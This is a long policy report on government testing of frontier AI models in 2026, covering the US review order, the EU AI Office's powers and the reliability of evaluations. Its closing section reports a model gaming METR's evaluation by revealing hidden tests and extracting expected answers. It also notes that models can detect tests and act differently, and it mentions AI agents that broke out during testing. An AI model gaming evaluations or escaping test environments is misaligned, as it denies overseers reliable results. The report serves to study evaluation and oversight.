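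The order is unclear about who does the testing. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing the process, and has them consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. It does not mention the testing centre. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, some officials were upset because they thought the order assigned a new group work the centre was already doing. CNA reports that the centre does play some part in the resulting framework.

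The order also doesn't specify what happens when a test finds a danger. Officials may share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate", but the developer doesn't have to fix anything, delay the launch or tell the public. The order's main practical response to dangerous cyber capabilities is a clearinghouse that helps companies and infrastructure operators find and patch vulnerabilities. Like AISI's public warnings, the clearinghouse leaves much of the work to the potential victims.

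The order gives nobody the power to approve or block a release. It expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under the order to end a review that ran past 30 days.

Industry's reaction was lukewarm. In the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to the vice president, called the shorter review "a minor win for the tech industry" but thought the order was otherwise much the same as the drafts that companies had complained about. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their launch plans, and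 added that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to turn this outline into a working framework. They finished on time, according to a White House official cited in Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but did not plan to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

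The order gives some idea of the framework's contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) expected rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure during the government's access. It could not establish who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. The question about foreign governments became important a month later, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers.

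Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There is a decent case for keeping the test questions secret, since a published benchmark would help developers train for the test and might also help attackers. The reason for keeping the rules of the procedure secret is less clear. De Mooy notes that the American government has for decades published the thresholds that trigger export controls, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

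She accepts that it is reasonable for a government to review powerful models before release. What she wants to know is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out:

- what makes a model subject to review
- how long a review can last, and whether the company may release the model when time runs out
- who gets early access, and on what criteria
- how a developer can challenge a decision
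- what the government will tell the public

In August 2026, about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The choice matters commercially because a bank or software company with early access can protect itself or build products before its competitors can.

### How voluntary the review is in practice

A company can lawfully refuse the review, but the government has other ways to pressure it and used some of them in 2026.

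The harshest measure came in June, when the government subjected Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to export controls. Forlini says this "effectively" took both models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days. Universities, hospitals and banks that had built services on Anthropic's models learned without warning that a government decision could cut off their access, and they had no published criteria for judging when it would return.

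The power to do this came from an export control law, and having a testing centre without regulatory powers did not change that power.

Government officials treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more gently. They worked closely with the company before the model's debut on 9 July, and De Mooy reports a two-week "gated" rollout, in which only selected organisations could use it. She argues that the episode left it unclear when the review period starts, what would justify extending it and what happens when it expires. She thinks the companies probably went along with this process because they expected resistance to do them more harm. Google also gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

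Procurement gives the government influence over any company that wants its business. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in May on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. According to NIST, the testing centre has also agreed to help evaluate AI products for the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. Purchasing conditions like these are less coercive than a licence requirement, because a developer can turn down government contracts and still sell to other customers.

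Shortly before Mythos Preview came out, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved when Trump signed the order in June. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, who feared that the government's say over trusted partners could lead to "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration".

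These episodes don't prove that a company would suffer for refusing a review. Only Anthropic lost access to its market, and it was already feuding with the administration, so OpenAI or Google might have been treated more leniently. The export controls were also separate from the order, and nobody has shown that a bad result under the new framework triggered them. But other developers know what happened to Anthropic, so the threat can influence their decision to cooperate without officials repeating it.

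Trump's advisers describe the system as a light alternative to regulation. In some respects a company might prefer a regulator, which normally has to publish its criteria, give reasons and allow an appeal. The voluntary review publicly offers developers none of these protections, and it is backed by an export-control power that can close a market overnight. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, also warned that an overzealous testing process could hinder innovation, whoever ran it.

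### The centre in late 2026

While the security agencies gained influence, the testing centre lost staff and direction. It still gets only $10 million a year. In April 2026, the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. Some officials thought the feud with Anthropic was the reason. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

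In June, people familiar with the matter told reporters that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had instructed the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new order. White House officials also made it take down its announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its staff continued to test models internally. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, lobbied to preserve the centre's role, perhaps because it preferred a civilian tester it already knew to the NSA.

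In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the halt was not complete. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. It also lists the centre's guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

The GLM-5.2 assessment and the centre's April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro both covered Chinese open-weight models. This may be partly because anyone can download and test such models. But if the centre publishes its findings on Chinese models and keeps those on American models private, American hospitals and banks learn little from the centre about the products they are most likely to buy.

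CNA, citing the news website The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

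Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute findings that embarrass American companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a security matter that officials handle in secret, and thinks this emphasis on security overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new force, which has 120 days to recommend federal policy on AI.

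Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. As a small team inside NIST, it could write excellent reports that nobody with power read. The June order had left it out, as had the section on AI threats in a national security memo published at about the same time.

The critics have more evidence so far. The White House had already stopped the centre's reports and pushed out a director before the new reporting arrangement, and the hoped-for money had not appeared by November. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a test result, but suppressing a report can also mislead buyers, who may assume that testers found nothing serious. Both predictions could come true if the centre gains influence inside the government while outsiders can no longer see its findings.

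### Protecting a tester without giving it powers

The American centre was drawn into a political fight even though it had no regulatory powers. Its assessments affected companies' reputations and security officials' plans, and that was enough to make people want to control it. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues had thought that having no regulatory powers helped safety institutes stay out of such fights.

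Congress could protect the centre without giving it authority over developers. A law could fix the director's term, provide a separate budget, and require the centre to publish its assessments within a set time unless it gave Congress a reason for secrecy. The publication requirement may be the most useful, because the centre's problems in 2026 were mostly about publication. A fixed term is less certain to work, since American courts have long argued over how far Congress can limit a president's power to dismiss officials.

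The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It suggests a different safeguard, in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would act as independent assessors and government agencies would keep the final decision. Because these centres don't depend on AI developers for money, the proposal would reduce the risk of capture by industry, but their dependence on the Defense Department makes them a weaker safeguard against political pressure.

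The main federal proposals in 2026 focused on companies. De Mooy describes two that were still bills when she wrote in August. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. In June, the law firm Pillsbury reported on a bipartisan discussion draft, the stage before a formal bill, that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override some state laws.

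As De Mooy and Pillsbury describe them, none of these proposals would stop the White House from choosing the centre's director or holding back its reports. The incident bill comes closest, since it would send some information to Congress whether or not the administration wanted to share it. An earlier bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have established the original institute in statute. A Senate committee approved it in 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it.

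Any duty to publish would also have to allow for classified tests. De Mooy proposes keeping the technical findings secret while publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Under this proposal, officials who failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, who investigates a government department from within.

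## The EU AI Office: testing with the power to fine

In the European Union, the office that tests an AI model can also punish its developer or order it to fix a dangerous flaw. The EU's 2024 AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the sole power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models. Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the clause requiring the Commission to entrust this work to its AI Office. The two are legally one body, because the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

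The rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By early December, the Commission had announced several requests for information, its mildest power, but no use of its other powers.

### Which models carry the extra duties

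The Act sorts models largely by how much computation went into training them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists four basic duties for the provider of such a model, meaning the company that puts it on the European market. The provider has to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content.

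The most advanced models also count as having "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can be classified as such. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold that ControlAI wants for Britain. The Commission can also designate a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops.

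A developer can work out its training computation in advance, whereas the American review depends on a classified benchmark. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A small model trained on the right data could be better at hacking than a much larger one, and the Commission would then have to notice and designate it.

Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission while the models are still in development. They must also test the models, including through organised attempts to misuse them. They have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) quotes the Commission's list of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful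 manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most of these are also on AISI's list.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its provider from the systemic-risk duties. The Act gives models that were already on the market in August 2025 a transition period, so for now two models from the same company can be under different obligations.

### From a question to a fine

The process usually starts with a request for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask for the documentation that a provider must already keep, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance, all of which the provider "shall supply". Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

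The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office test a model itself, either to check compliance when the company hasn't provided enough information or to investigate a systemic risk across the EU. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it can demand access to the model through the interface that programmers normally use, or access to the source code.

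The third power, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets the Commission "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply, so the request is effectively an order. A company can also offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding before closing the matter.

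Under Article 93, the Commission's power to order a safety repair depends on testing. The first clause lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but not with Article 55, which sets out the safety duties for systemic-risk models. To make a developer repair a safeguard, the Commission has to use the second clause, which requires an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has only a general requirement of necessity. If the Office can't test a model competently, it will struggle to order a specific repair.

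Fines are the last enforcement step, and the European Commission's *Article 101* caps them at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, ignored an information request or answered it misleadingly, refused access for an evaluation, or disobeyed an order under Article 93. The company sees the preliminary findings and can reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

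None of these articles requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The Office is a regulator that can question developers at any time and pull a model from the market, but it isn't a licensing authority of the kind ControlAI proposes.

### How deep compelled access could go

In July 2026, the European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which allows it to demand access to a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and tools to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. This access can match that of the provider's own employees. The provider may not impose technical limits that interfere with a proper evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds.

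The Commission can also make the provider stop logging the Commission's activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. A developer that could watch the tests might learn which weaknesses the Office was looking for and train the next version to pass. A company that takes part voluntarily could easily refuse this condition.

The regulation also sets terms for outside experts. They must declare their interests, have adequate security for confidential material, and stay independent throughout their appointment. The Commission must consider any contracts they had with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract doesn't automatically rule them out. The provider can object to an expert in writing. The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, keep a standing list, or pick members of the scientific panel directly.

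One provision resembles the American export controls of June. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes an initial finding that the provider broke the law and points to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Unlike the American controls, this power has published conditions. A company might still argue in court that the Commission exceeded its authority by including an interim ban in a procedural regulation, since the Act mentions restriction and withdrawal but not interim versions of either.

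The ordinary route is slower. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see the Commission's file. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't define what counts as doing that well. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills that gap. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and other groups. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider, while the third, on safety and security, is only for the few with systemic-risk models.

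Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board have accepted as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A signatory can show that it follows the Code's practices instead of persuading officials that its own method satisfies the Act. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Under Article 101, it must take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

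The promise is still enforceable only through the Act. Signing the Code doesn't excuse a breach of the law, and if a company signed it and then ignored it, officials could use the Code to identify what the company had failed to do. This gives some legal force to technical commitments much like those companies made at Seoul in 2024.

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that other parts of the Act and the Code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta declined to sign, and the list includes no major Chinese developer.

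A provider can legally decline to sign the Code. It still has the same duties under the Act and must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. This probably means more questions from the Office and more work for the company's lawyers. The Office must also judge an unfamiliar safety method, which takes more technical skill than checking a company against the Code.

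### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, calls the AI Office's supervision before August 2026 "very cooperative". His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, three weeks after the Office's enforcement powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

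The requests came in two sets. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which dates them to 29 August, says that one set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly said they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. By Mondaq's account, the figure of more than 30 refers to the copyright requests, although some reports give the impression that the Office questioned that many companies about safety.

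On the wording of Articles 91 and 101, the requests look binding, though this is not entirely clear. Article 91 does not let model companies ignore a simple request, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Mondaq also calls the requests legally binding. But Mätzler reports that the Office titled them "Simple request for information", and under the Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may lawfully ignore a simple request. No court has had to decide the point, because the companies that received safety questions replied.

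In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the requests as the law's first real test. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office wrote to the two companies after finding their voluntary disclosures about the summer's hacking incidents insufficient.

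Virkkunen later gave a more precise account. On 9 November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the companies had answered the first questions and the Office was analysing the replies. The previous Friday, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents, asking how many there had been, which models caused them and which had happened in Europe. Some news outlets had already described the October requests as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step.

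| Power | Source | Use announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To request documents and information | Article 91 | Yes, from late August, on safety, security, copyright and incidents |
| To test a model with compelled access | Article 92 | None |
| To order repairs, restriction or withdrawal | Article 93 | None |
| To keep a model off the market in an emergency | Regulation 2026/1755 | None |
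| To fine | Article 101 | None |

The Office has not yet used the last four powers. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so this doesn't mean that the Office has given up on them. The Commission sent more requests for information on 2 December, when a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images took effect. But The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that those requests went to app stores, Google Search and Meta under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

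### Incidents during testing

The summer's break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's model testing exposed a possible gap in the Act. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had done something similar. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt how far the Commission's powers reach in such cases. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

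According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission will not apply the Act to testing as such, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. A company could reply that a model nobody has offered for sale isn't on the market, whatever it does. But the Act already places some obligations on providers before release, including the duty to notify the Commission about a systemic-risk model during development, and this supports the Commission's case.

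Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during testing. The Commission rejects this, and a court may have to settle the dispute. If the critics are right, the Office can't act on the kind of accident that prompted its most detailed questions so far. British campaigners who want to copy the European model would need a law that explicitly covers the testing phase.

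### Do companies tell a regulator less?

Defenders of Britain's arrangement expect companies to hide things from a body that can fine them. The AI Act gives companies some reason to be careful, because an honest answer to an Article 91 request may become evidence against them. Lawyers may also answer on a company's behalf. Replies will probably be accurate, since a false one can bring a fine, but no fuller than required.

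The record is mixed on whether companies stop talking to a regulator that can fine them. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, an official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. When they briefed the Commission in July, both companies knew it might be able to fine them in August. This is decent evidence that the prospect of fines doesn't immediately silence companies, though they also had a legal duty to report serious incidents.

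By November Virkkunen was less satisfied. She confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, but said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She didn't attribute all of this to concealment, because she thought the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. AISI had the same problem in its own tests in July. A reporting requirement doesn't help with incidents a company hasn't noticed.

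So far, voluntary access has produced much more than the threat of compulsion. AISI has tested models before release with some of the usual filters switched off, and has studied companies' internal monitoring systems. The Commission has obtained written answers and incident reports. It has also tested Anthropic's Mythos, but only after a months-long delay that followed American export controls, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. AISI had tested an early version in April.

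The comparison is partly unfair to the European approach because the Commission could not compel access until August 2026. Before then it relied on voluntary access, as AISI does, and had a shorter history with the companies. AISI's advantage may come from its money, testers and contacts as much as from its lack of powers. There is also no sign that being subject to European fines made OpenAI or Anthropic less open with AISI. A fairer test would be whether companies become more guarded after the Commission carries out an evaluation under Article 92.

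An EU official admitted anonymously that the Mythos delay could happen again. An American order could block a European demand for access, much as it could block a British one. The EU could close a larger market to the company than Britain could, but that would also cut off European users.

### Can the Office judge a model?

A regulator that lacks technical skill may ask the wrong questions or accept poor answers, and deep access to a model's weights is of little use if it can't interpret what it finds. The AI Office has about 125 staff, but it enforces rules on copyright and on some AI systems as well as on dangerous capabilities, so the total doesn't show how many of them can test a frontier model. In July the Commission announced 38 more posts for monitoring AI companies.

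Benifei thinks the staffing is nowhere near enough for the risks and wants the Office to have more technical staff, political backing and operational independence. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, says the Office needs "far more people and technical expertise".

The Commission has borrowed some of the expertise. The scientific panel's members have backgrounds in frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, and serve for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Virkkunen convened them on 9 October to discuss the incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* adds that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is now the Office's lead scientific adviser and will support its testing of models.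 They can help the Office choose its questions and interpret the results, but a panel of part-time advisers can't replace a permanent team that builds and runs tests every week, as AISI's does. The conflict-of-interest rules are sensible, but they also make recruitment harder because many people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked for the companies that make them.

The Office can get around part of the problem by making developers pay for outside testing. Virkkunen says the Act requires providers of very capable models to bring in external experts, and the August requests covered how they had done so. The Office then has to judge the quality of these evaluations, which is easier than doing its own. It would still need its own or hired testers when it suspected an evaluation was wrong, and it would need an evaluation of its own before ordering a specific repair.

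The Commission tells its critics that the system already works. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" and says they have forced companies to give information to regulators, though he declined to give details. He also says the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Virkkunen has pointed to the panel's advice and to the Office's guidance to companies on how to evaluate models and how much time to allow.

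The AI Office's power to fine answers the complaint about missing powers better than the one about missing skill. Until the Commission publishes an evaluation, or at least describes one, outsiders can't tell whether its staff would find what AISI found in Astra. AISI has published enough of its methods and failures for people to form an opinion of its skill.

The AI Office's independence is also a concern, much as it is at the American testing centre. The Office is part of the Commission, which also handles the EU's trade relations with the United States. President Trump has objected to European fines on American technology companies, and most of the developers the Office supervises are American. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has proposed talks with the leading laboratories on slowing AI development, and she needs their goodwill for this. If the Office's evaluators found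 a serious flaw in an American model, the commissioners deciding whether to restrict it would have all of this in mind.

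## Whether test results are reliable enough to decide a release

Some orders the European Commission can give developers depend on a test result. A stricter law might ban the release of any model that scored above a certain level. In either case, officials would eventually have to defend a test result in court, and many people who run the tests doubt that the results are good enough for that.

AISI calls model evaluations "a new and rapidly evolving science". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company used to tie stricter safeguards to fixed levels of capability, but then couldn't tell whether some of its models had passed those levels. It concluded that the science can't yet provide "dispositive answers". An outside agency with a few weeks to test a model will probably do no better than a developer with full access to it. AISI's chair also raised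 an economic concern, warning in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation".

The reply is that if regulators wait for better tests, the developer will decide on the same poor evidence, with a financial interest in the outcome. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) agrees that evaluations can't show that a model is safe, but argues that AISI should still be able to compel access and block releases. It argues that regulators in other industries can insist on better evidence because they can refuse approval. On this view, testing methods may stay poor until someone has that power over AI.

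The two sides mostly agree that the tests are poor. They disagree about who should decide on a release until the tests improve. The answer depends on how large the errors are and how they would be treated under a rule.

### A 16-hour rule and a model that cheats

METR, the independent evaluator, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. It collects tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

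p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so METR calls h the "50% time horizon". A horizon of 11 hours means the model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

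In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In some tasks it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would mark its work. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on what it did with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
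|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | METR gave none |

Suppose Parliament had banned the release of any model with a horizon above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its readings unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Under METR's usual scoring, Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, so OpenAI could have released it. If METR had discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, Sol would have been far over the limit.

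Parliament could write the scoring method into the law, but it would have trouble choosing one. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model didn't do the work. But if the law banned the release of models with high scores, a model that cheated more would score lower and reach the market more easily.

Even an agreed scoring method wouldn't make the rule workable, because 16 hours falls within both intervals, 5 to 40 hours and 13 to 11,400 hours. Neither estimate can therefore prove that Sol is above or below 16 hours. If the regulator has to prove that Sol is above the limit, the model goes on sale, but if OpenAI has to prove that it is below, the model stays off the market. The outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, which Parliament would have decided before anyone ran a test.

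METR did not consider any of the figures robust, but it still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A regulator could sensibly reason the same way, but a court would then be reviewing an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and part of the evidence would have come from the company that wanted to release the model. METR also noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

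METR has since improved its test with a November update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That should make measurements near a 16-hour line more reliable, but the models are improving too. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

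### Where the errors come from

Long tasks are expensive to write and to time, so evaluators have few of them. After METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and none took more than 30. A few tasks can therefore have a large effect on a strong model's result. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, and the estimate fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the difference came from high scores on a few optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

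The choice of curve also affects the result. When METR's analyst recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though that would have been a better performance. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to a 50% success rate at a longer task length. The human times are also noisy, since only about 80% of individual attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length.

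METR also found a mistake in its own fitting, and correcting it reduced its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If a law banned models above a certain horizon, a correction like that could make a banned model legal even though the model hadn't changed.

In January, METR (2026) put the usual error in measuring a model's time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. Since the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, the measure can still show the trend over a year or two, but a regulator can't use it to tell whether a particular model is at 14 hours or 18.

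Some test questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems each checked by three experts, became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI released it in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) described an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed. In 59.4% of them, the test or the instructions were at fault. Often the automatic marking required a detail the instructions had never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so it rejected working code. Every frontier model OpenAI checked had also been trained on at least some of the problems and answers.

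OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Overly strict marking and vague instructions fail good work, while marking that checks too little passes incomplete work. Because the errors run in both directions, a regulator couldn't correct the scores by adding a fixed margin.

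These benchmarks measure coding rather than danger, but OpenAI uses such results in its safety decisions and warns that faulty results can misrepresent a safety case. The benchmarks were public, so anyone could look for mistakes in them, but outsiders can't do the same for the classified cyber benchmark used in the American review.

Test results can also differ from performance in real use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack, and that agents do worse on messier work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer visually. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, based on data on how OpenAI and Google use it internally.

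A model can also be more dangerous in real use than its test results suggest. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that small changes to a product built on a model can override its safety features, so the public may learn little about the version on sale from a result for the version AISI tested. AISI's chair wrote in 2024 that many risks come from how people deploy a model rather than from the model itself. Permission to release a model based on its test score would therefore extend a result for one version in one setting to whatever customers later do with it.

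METR says a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to find the right tools for each model, repeat failed runs and check the results for cheating. The 30 days in the American review would allow one careful measurement but leave little time to dispute the result.

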